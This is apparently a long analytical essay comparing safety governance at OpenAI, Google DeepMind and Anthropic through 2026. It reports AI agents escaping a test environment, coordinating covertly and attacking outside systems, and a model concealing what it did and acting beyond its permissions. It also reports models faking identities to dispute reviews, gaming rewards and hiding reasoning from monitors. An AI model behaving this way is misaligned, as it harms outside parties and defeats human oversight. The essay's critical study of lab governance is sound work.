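In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

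Chen argued that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models, and told WIRED that it needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". WIRED's report also includes the remark that "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", and such challenges give a growing company a reason to put one person in charge.

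Microsoft's security buddies, who joined each product when planning began, are a good precedent for Chen's argument. A safety researcher who helps design a model's training may prevent a fault that a later test would only detect.

NASA's history supports the opposite reading, since its safety staff depended on the program they oversaw for funding. SUBSAFE keeps technical authority separate from cost and schedule, but at OpenAI Glaese answers for both research progress and safety. When the two conflict, she may have to decide alone, whereas two executives might previously have argued the matter before the chief executive.

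We can't tell from the reporting line whether growth diluted OpenAI's safety culture or professionalized it. Minutes of a disagreement would be enough if they showed a safety team asking to delay a project and someone other than the project's head making the decision.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

On August 17 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July (relayed in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, The Next Web). Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with biological risk and cyber risk assigned separately. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

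OpenAI rejected this account the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts agree that senior staff are each responsible for one field of risk, but differ over whether people arranged this way still make up a team. Constantin objected in the original article that no single team now kept track of risk as a whole. According to OpenAI, Jain does this in addition to her other work.

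Dividing safety work by subject lets a biologist work beside the people building safeguards against biological misuse. It also risks what Vaughan called structural secrecy, because some dangers span several subjects. If an agent breaks out of a test and attacks another company, the problem involves cybersecurity, how engineers trained the agent, and who was watching it.

### Agents outside the test environment

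In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and California later sued the company over it.

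OpenAI merged safety and research in the same month, too late for the new reporting lines to have had much effect on the incident either way. The incident is better evidence about the arrangements OpenAI already had. The company had a framework, specialist teams and years of published safety reports, but much of that work focused on what might happen after release, and these agents did their damage during testing.

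OpenAI strengthened its safeguards afterward, but they soon failed again, according to Robinson. His account appears in a long and rather sensational Chinese retelling of his essay, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but nothing shut the model down automatically, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. NASA had much the same problem responding to a detected fault during Columbia's flight.

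OpenAI did respond, even though doing so slowed its own training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18, one day after the Financial Times story, that the company had paused its frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped. The pause is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI was simply running down its safety work before a share sale. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, having just disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

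Each pause is evidence that someone at OpenAI could stop expensive work on safety grounds. But OpenAI needed a second pause about five weeks after the first, which suggests that the earlier fixes were inadequate. Disclosure was also a problem. Jackson (2026) wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell officials that its agents had got into Australian government medical data.

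### The model OpenAI cancelled

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model could finish difficult tasks without human help more often than its predecessors, and it wrote better. It had also done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported Jain's description of both:

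- **Deception.** The model was not always honest in telling users what it had and hadn't done.
- **Scope authorization.** It pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

Taking unauthorized actions and concealing them is worse than either fault alone, because a user can't correct an action that the model conceals. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

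The cancellation is the clearest case at OpenAI of a safety finding changing a decision when the change was expensive. The company's annual developer conference was the next day. Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI staged the cancellation to make its technology sound powerful. But the company had other reasons to look careful that week. Beaumont (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

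Zeff reported that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and Beaumont also attributed the decision to stop the model to researchers' concerns. The evaluations gave those researchers firmer evidence than Thiokol's engineers had the night before Challenger's launch, but someone still had to treat the scores as a reason to stop. The case therefore supports a combination of culture and process, though it doesn't show how much of either OpenAI could lose before a similar model was released. It would help to know whether OpenAI set the passing score before it saw the results.

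The comparison to GPT-6 Astra has another problem. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations "at a higher rate" than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so its behavior there may not predict its behavior elsewhere. But if a company mainly asks whether each model is worse than the last, its standard can slip a little with every release, as NASA's standard for O-ring erosion did, and a fixed limit would prevent that.

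The cancellation was also a smaller sacrifice than abandoning the technology would have been. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults. Jackson gave the company credit for the decision but thought no private company should make such decisions alone, since the next one might be harder and OpenAI's competitors might be less careful.

### Draft rules for training

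On the same day OpenAI published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. (In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error, earning rewards for success.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case of the kind used in aviation. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a detailed Chinese summary of the rules. Several of them answer problems that OpenAI or other organizations have had:

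| Proposed rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| A training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. | The alarm that went unanswered for two and a half hours |
| Someone from outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. | Reviews in which silence counts as agreement |
| Each senior reviewer can veto the run. | Decisions by consensus, for which nobody is accountable |
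| The senior leader in charge of a run answers for its safety case, and safety counts in performance reviews. | Rewards that depend only on capability and speed |
| The company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings after an investigation. | Delayed disclosure |

These rules are what professionalization should look like, because they are specific and arrived within weeks of the failures they address. The automatic pause seems especially valuable because it works at any hour and doesn't require a junior employee to interrupt an expensive run.

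The veto is harder to assess. The reviewers are the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. If the July reporting lines still apply, the head of safety may have to veto a run that her manager wants to continue. She would have the formal right to do so, but her career might depend on the person she overruled. The rules do open safety cases to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can approve or reject safety decisions but can act only on the information it receives. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has publicly warned of catastrophic loss of control, joined that committee on September 9.

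OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody predicted. It published the rules while it was still introducing them internally. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had four years and still missed the fire risk. OpenAI would need a new document for every major training run, under much greater time pressure, and its staff could easily end up filling in a template. The rules are working if the dissenting reports sometimes change how a run proceeds.

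In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's wider system, which has separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and a process for responding to incidents. The attention to research and internal use is a change of emphasis, since OpenAI's best-known safety documents had accompanied launches.

### Robinson's argument from trial and error

Robinson announced his resignation on October 3 in an essay for The Atlantic. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, so he was criticizing a system he had helped to write. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes the problem he saw as one of culture rather than a missing rule.

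Robinson began from OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He accepted that the company had thrived this way, but wrote that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". A company can learn from a failure only if it can still fix things afterward, and Robinson cited Christiano's warning that a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control could come very soon.

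He also thought that OpenAI's tests were too crude to make up for this. A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave well because of it, so a high score doesn't prove that it will behave well in use. Before companies built substantially stronger models, he wanted new science to determine how models act when nobody is watching.

Robinson proposed running AI laboratories like nuclear plants or busy airports. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In three and a half years, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing a reactor from melting down. If he is right, OpenAI professionalized its safety work oddly, by hiring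 AI experts and giving them safety duties while recruiting few or no people from industries that manage lethal hazards.

Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. He thought they were too busy rushing from one launch to the next to consider major changes, and concluded that the pressure for change would have to come from outside the company.

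*OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. This last measure would answer Robinson's main worry if OpenAI keeps to it. The others are further improvements to the safeguards, which he had described as the company's usual method.

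People who knew the company disagreed about the essay. Joshua Achiam, who had spent nearly nine years at OpenAI, thought the central criticism was right, and said that safety practices that had been good enough a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, pointed out that aviation learned its safety lessons from terrible accidents over decades, and that AI doesn't have that much time. His comment makes trial and error look worse, but it also makes the nuclear comparison less useful, because the nuclear industry also learned from disaster and its engineers now understand their main hazards well. An experienced reactor engineer could teach OpenAI how to plan for operator error and respond to alarms, but couldn't tell it how a new model will behave.

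Others defended iterative deployment as a great success or suggested that people who resign over safety should first disclose how much company stock they have sold. A departing employee's finances are relevant to his motives, but Robinson's reasoning can be judged without knowing his finances.

Robinson's argument also differs from the dilution view. Leike complained that OpenAI's safety culture had declined, whereas Robinson mainly criticized trial and error, a method that had been part of the company's success from early on. On his account, OpenAI could have become less safe even if its culture had stayed intact as it grew, because trial and error is riskier with an agent that can break into other companies' computers than with a chatbot that gives a wrong answer. Slower hiring would do little to reduce that risk.

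### Bad news inside the company

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information outside the company's procedures. Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, responded that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information mattered a great deal and OpenAI hadn't said enough about it. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, its source for the resignation, reported no connection between the two events.

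A company that holds dangerous technology has to control its secrets, and the researchers may have broken a reasonable rule. Either way, safety staff who don't know exactly what the three did may become more cautious about passing on bad news, even through proper channels. OpenAI could reduce that risk by explaining the case to its employees in more detail than it can give the public.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the debate. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another option under discussion was to keep the strongest models for internal use only.

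The sources gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at winning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. Monitors have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or produce a cover story, which would weaken the monitoring that OpenAI's draft rules depend on.

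Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

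Two dozen anonymous people are a good number for a news story, but they are a tiny share of the staff at two large companies. The article also groups the two companies together, so it can't show how common these fears are at OpenAI. The companies could survey their safety staff to find out, and publish the results.

The sources' comments nevertheless don't fit a simple version of dilution, in which newcomers stop caring about danger. At a company where three and a half years counts as long service, many of the worried employees must be fairly new, and growth doesn't seem to have removed their concern. As at Boeing, the more pressing question is whether people who notice a hazard can get a decision changed. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra did, but some of those who spoke to Axios evidently weren't confident that they would succeed the next time.

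## What became of Google DeepMind's safety review bodies inside Google?

DeepMind's founders sold their London laboratory to Google in January 2014, so they had to protect its safety norms inside a much larger company with its own products and shareholders. They wanted a board with power over their most dangerous technology. By late 2026, DeepMind had internal councils led by executives and a detailed frontier safety framework, and it had recently decided to keep its strongest model from the public. Outsiders can't tell what part the councils played in that decision, and Google can rewrite the principles the councils apply.

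### The board of 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. When Google bought the company, it agreed to set up an ethics board and not to put DeepMind's technology to military use. According to *Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Suleyman pressed Google hardest for the board but lacked the political skill to get his way.

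Google never published the board's membership. A first meeting with outside advisers took place in 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI a few months later. In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), the journalist Hal Hodson described an agreement from the time of the sale that gave an ethics board legal control of any AGI DeepMind might build. One of his sources said all three founders sat on that board.

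If Hodson's sources were right, the founders had won unusually strong stopping authority. But it applied to AGI, which did not yet exist, so the board could not have acted until someone declared that AGI had arrived. The public also can't read the agreement, which makes it hard for them to defend.

The founders also spent years trying to loosen Google's control of the laboratory. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. It had funded DeepMind's research through years of heavy losses, and few companies would give up control of the results after that.

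DeepMind's health business had a more open review body. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of outside reviewers, published their names and let them criticize its work with hospitals in annual reports. In their 2018 report, the reviewers asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Google's parent company, Alphabet, later told it to break a promise. That November Google announced that it would absorb the main health team, and the panel, which had no power over the decision, came to an end.

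### Councils and a framework

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Fortune (2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep up in the AI race and quoted chief executive Sundar Pichai saying it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Mallaby argues that after consumers took to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". About five months later, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime".

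The merger gave Hassabis more people and computing power and made DeepMind responsible for Gemini, the family of models behind many Google products. From then on, the people reviewing a model's risks worked for the unit that had to deliver it.

Two internal councils do much of the reviewing. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, which Legg has led, considers extreme risks from very capable systems. Google has said who leads the councils and roughly what they do, but it doesn't publish minutes, votes or a list of projects they have stopped.

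| Body | Known members | Known powers | Published decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ethics board** (promised in 2014) | None named by Google. Hodson's source listed the three founders. | Legal control of any AGI, according to Hodson | None |
| **DeepMind Health reviewers** (2016–2018) | All of them, from outside the company | Could investigate and publish, but not stop work | Annual reports |
| **Responsibility and Safety Council** | Its leaders, who have included DeepMind's chief operating officer | Reviews projects against Google's AI principles | No regular record |
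| **AGI Safety Council** | Its leader, Shane Legg | Reviews extreme risks and how staff apply the safety framework | No regular record |

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by giving useful help with a biological weapon. Staff set an alert threshold below each level so they have time to respond before a model reaches it.

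Google revised the framework in February and September 2025. Under the February version, a model that has reached a critical level can go to general release only after a governance body finds its safety case adequate. The September version added harmful manipulation to the list of risks and extended safety-case reviews to some large internal deployments, the kind of deployment in which OpenAI's agents caused damage in July 2026.

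On paper this is stopping authority, and it is much more specific than anything Google published about the ethics board. But the framework mentions several bodies that might review a model without clearly giving one of them the decision, which helps explain why the Future of Life Institute couldn't establish who can halt a deployment independently of DeepMind's executives. Google also wrote that it might adopt some of the safeguards only if other developers adopt similar ones. This condition is reasonable because a dangerous capability is available to everyone if a competitor sells it without safeguards. But it also makes Google's standard depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

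### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, a short document on the model's abilities, limits and testing, 22 days later. TechCrunch reported that experts found the card sparse and that the card didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework. Google added more detail later that spring, including that the model had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks.

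The framework did detect something, but users had the model for weeks before Google told them about it. Google explained that the release was "experimental" and that a full model card would follow when the model became generally available. It said it had already tested the model for safety. By early April, though, Google was offering the model to everyone who used the Gemini app and charging developers for access.

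If a duty begins at "general availability", the company can decide when it begins by choosing how to label a release. The delay may have occurred only because an overworked team finished a document late. Even that would be informative, because Google is one of the richest companies in the world and could have hired enough people to finish it on time.

In August 2025, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI. The letter accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before, where companies promised to be open about how they test their strongest models and how governments and other outsiders take part. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined the model.

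Google could argue that a late model card still complied, because the commitments set no deadline in days. But safety information is most useful to outsiders before or soon after a launch, when someone can still object. The legislators had no power to demand the documents, and they wrote five months after the model came out.

### The weapons pledge

The Responsibility and Safety Council uses Google's AI principles as its standard. Google wrote them in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the US military. They included a promise not to build AI for weapons. On February 4, 2025, Google removed that promise and another about surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, explained the change in a blog post by saying that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should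 lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

Google published its first revision of the Frontier Safety Framework on the same day, so its rules for catastrophic misuse became more detailed as it removed a flat prohibition. Counting only pages of safety documentation would show an improvement and miss that removal.

Google didn't have to overrule the council to make this change. The council would once have had to reject a weapons project, but it could now consider one as a question of oversight and legality. The people responsible for Google's business can edit the requirements, unlike managers in the SUBSAFE submarine program who want to sail.

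The change had practical effects in April 2026, when Google agreed to supply AI to the US Defense Department. Anthropic had just fought the department because Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons without a human in the loop. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes Google's deal as letting the department use its models "for essentially whatever the government wants". The essay calls this a cautionary tale because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing of the kind would happen.

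### Turner's resignation and the union

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on July 15, 2026, Alex Turner describes trying to stop that deal. He wrote a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts in his own time and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. He also argued his case over lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner writes that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't give in, and that the company then quietly signed. Nobody had evaluated his framework. Hassabis maintained that Google's AI principles "haven't changed".

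Turner describes the underlying mistake as "building a world-reshaping technology on personal trust". Even if Hassabis and Dean both had excellent values, their colleagues would still have had no right to a hearing, no way to see why an objection failed, and no protection if either man changed his mind or changed jobs. A good culture makes people more likely to raise concerns, but it doesn't oblige anyone to answer them.

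Dean seems to have agreed with much of what Turner wanted. In March he had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department. But his sympathy and seniority didn't change the contract. Three weeks after Turner published his essay, Google announced that Dean was leaving and that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day management, so staff who had relied on either man's word had to start again with someone else.

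Turner himself addresses some of the possible replies to his criticism, including that the people he criticizes were saving their influence for a more important fight, and that the Defense Department would have refused his terms anyway. He is also one former employee describing a decision that went against him. Whether to accept a military contract is also a different question from whether a model is safe to release. A review body could be excellent at testing for biological risks and have no say over customers. Many people also think a democratic government should decide how its armed forces use AI.

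That last reply answers Turner's view of the contract better than his view of how Google made the decision. He had expert advice and access to one of the most senior people in the company, yet Google never formally assessed his proposal. An employee worried about a model's behavior might do better, since the councils exist for such cases. Google could show that by publishing how many concerns staff had raised with the councils and what happened next.

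Some of Turner's colleagues have looked for power outside management. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* describes AI workers as a rare check on their employers, and cites the Guardian on DeepMind staff who feared their work made them complicit in Israel's war in Gaza. AI CERTs reports that a union wrote to Google on May 5, 2026, asking it to recognize DeepMind's London staff. About 1,000 people were eligible to be represented, and 98% of the votes cast were in favor, though that figure doesn't indicate turnout. A DeepMind spokesperson said the request was at an early stage.

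A recognized union could give employees a body that managers must negotiate with, which Turner lacked. It would still be a poor substitute for a safety review, because its members have jobs to protect and it can't inspect a model on behalf of the public.

### DeepMind loses its chief executive

*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced a reorganization of DeepMind on August 5. Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, and nobody took the title of chief executive. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hassabis explained the change by saying that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. Hassabis would concentrate on AGI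 strategy and scientific uses of AI.

This could help safety, because Hassabis now has time to think about the largest risks and no longer has to answer for each quarter's product launches. It could also leave him as a respected adviser whom the company is free to ignore. This resembles a problem Weber described, since DeepMind's independence had rested heavily on its founder's reputation, and his successor holds an ordinary post in Google's hierarchy.

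In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three DeepMind engineers described power moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and said the laboratory was losing some of its independence as Google absorbed it. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Their comments were about the laboratory's identity and autonomy, and don't show that safety reviews had become weaker.

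Production pressure was high. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees in April that DeepMind had to move faster, as Anthropic pulled ahead. By August, Google's next flagship model was months late and several leaders of the Gemini project had left. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Google announced Dean's departure and the change in Hassabis's role on the same day, but said the two were unconnected.

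The staffing figures complicate the dilution view because newcomers probably make up a smaller share of staff than they did in 2023. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) cites estimates from the data firm Zeki that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. If a tenth of these staff leave each year, the tenure formula puts 57% of them in their first year at the earlier ratio and 18% at the later one. Even if departures had doubled to a fifth, the later share would be only 33%.

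By that measure, DeepMind was diluting its culture much faster in 2023 than in 2026, when its employees complained most about losing it. They feared a transfer of control, which has little to do with how many colleagues are new. The formula also doesn't account for who leaves. A quarter of those who left in the year before Zeki's report went to Anthropic, which competes with DeepMind partly by presenting itself as the more careful company.

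### Ninety people move to global affairs

Later in August the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs division, which runs the company's lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarizes the report, which drew on an internal e-mail. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. The transfer was part of a wider reorganization in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

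Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building, and some asked to join research groups instead. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would become worse at detecting threats.

Google had moved similar teams before, in both directions:

| Date | Move | Google's explanation |
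|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed products against the AI principles, joined the compliance unit in global affairs. | "More centralized governance across all Google product areas" |
| January 2024 | The same team lost its leader, and Google restructured it. | The work would continue in a stronger form. |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams moved from Google Research into DeepMind. | "To be closer to where the models are built and scaled" |
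| September 2026 | DeepMind's responsibility team moves into global affairs. | Part of a wider reorganization |

The explanation in Google's 2024 *Building for our AI future* is almost exactly the argument staff made against the transfer two years later. As with OpenAI's merger of safety and research, both arrangements can be defended, because a tester who works beside the engineers hears about new capabilities early but may depend on their approval.

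But independence from the Gemini teams is worth less if the new manager has a different conflict of interest. A division that lobbies governments has reasons to want reassuring test results and to worry about who sees unfavorable ones. Members of the Responsible Innovation team had raised this concern in 2022. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that some of them feared their work would shift toward protecting Google and away from preventing harm to consumers. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* notes that when Google restructured the team, a spokesperson did not detail how its work would be strengthened.

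The 2022 team worked in global affairs' office of compliance and integrity, so global affairs does more than lobby. Testers placed there might gain direct access to lawyers who can tell a product team to stop. Because of new legal duties in Europe and California, a warning from compliance may carry more weight than one from a researcher.

The organization chart doesn't show which effect is larger. It would help to know how many days before a launch the team receives a model, whether it gets the final version, and whether its members can still read the Gemini teams' internal discussions. If none of this changes after September, the staff's main practical fear will have proved wrong. Formal independence won't make up for the loss if the team starts learning about new capabilities from finished products.

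### Gemini 4 Argon

On September 30, a few weeks after the transfer, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public and gave access only to a limited group, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

The decision suggests that production pressure does not now determine everything at DeepMind. Google was behind its competitors, its co-founder had been demanding speed, and Alphabet's shares had fallen about 5% on the news of the August reorganization. A strong public launch would have helped with all three problems. The decision is stronger evidence of professionalization than any revision of the framework, because the company gave something up by making it.

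Google gave up less than it might have, though. Selected customers could still use the model, and Google could still advertise how powerful it was. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra two days earlier, so holding back a model was also less of a competitive risk than usual. The decision is weak evidence about the review bodies, because the AGI Safety Council may have insisted on the restriction, or Pichai may have decided on it with his lawyers. If the council insisted, the process worked and would probably work again under another chief executive. Otherwise, the public was relying on Pichai's judgment, much as Turner had relied on Dean's.

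### What a parent company adds

Google has given DeepMind resources that a laboratory of its original size could not have afforded. These include 90 people for one responsibility team, a central Trust and Safety organization, and lawyers who follow regulation on several continents. Google's security may be its most valuable contribution, since a stolen model has none of its developer's safeguards. After hackers broke into Google in 2009, the company rebuilt its identity system more thoroughly than Microsoft did. Alphabet's profits also mean that DeepMind can delay a model without missing payroll, which a start-up between funding rounds may be unable to do.

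In exchange, DeepMind lost control over the rules its reviewers apply, where those reviewers work, and who buys its models. All three changed between February 2025 and September 2026, and each time Google acted within its rights as the owner. Google mostly added capacity to find and fix problems, but it took away the power to refuse, which the founders had tried to secure in 2014.

They might not have used that power well. An independent DeepMind would have needed billions of dollars from somebody, and OpenAI's history suggests a nonprofit structure doesn't keep commercial pressure out for long. Dean still seems to think ownership matters. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company would leave his new venture, Discovery Loop, free to make choices that weren't purely in its financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing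 power.

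## Do written safety commitments hold under pressure at Anthropic and other AI developers?

Google owns DeepMind, so it can rewrite the principles that DeepMind's councils apply. Anthropic has no parent company, but it can rewrite its own rules, and it revised its frontier safety framework eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. The company kept its written commitments when the burden was moderate. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. That promise could have been the most burdensome to keep, and Anthropic had never had to act on it.

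### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

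Growth was one reason Anthropic put its safety commitments in writing. In February 2026, the company explained that it had wanted a "forcing function" that would make the importance of safeguards clear to "the large and growing organization" (Anthropic, 2026). This is close to the professionalization view, since an employee who has never met the founders can still read the policy.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, the same version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

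Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying it out. The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions about models, checking major contracts, making sure the work has enough resources and handling reports of violations. The officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect most of the board. The board and trust must also approve the assessment if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers pose similar risks anyway.

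Anthropic's policy gives a named officer real authority, but less independence than the US Navy gives the technical authority in its submarine safety program. The officer shares the final decision with the person also responsible for the company's revenue. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

### Four lapses and one expensive safeguard

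In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the policy's first year, which it disclosed in October 2024. Staff finished one round of tests three days late. They replaced the policy's provisional tests of how well a model works on its own without updating the policy, though one reading of it required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, so they could have understated the danger. In one field, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

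Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. Its disclosure of the three-day delay suggests that it cared about more than appearances. But it dealt with the late tests partly by extending the testing interval from three months to six, and it replaced the numerical margin with a more general requirement. It had sensible reasons, since the short interval led to rushed testing and nobody could yet estimate the margin reliably. Still, both changes brought the rules closer to what staff had already been doing.

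The policy's best result came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards. These include classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold or only come close. Without a written threshold, Anthropic could easily have used that uncertainty as an excuse to wait, but it says it applied the safeguards in such cases anyway.

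We have only the company's word that the policy caused this. Some competitors introduced similar classifiers, which could mean that they copied Anthropic or that any careful developer would have done the same. Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard that month, so it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it. The argument is plausible, but the narrower standard is also easier to meet.

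### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

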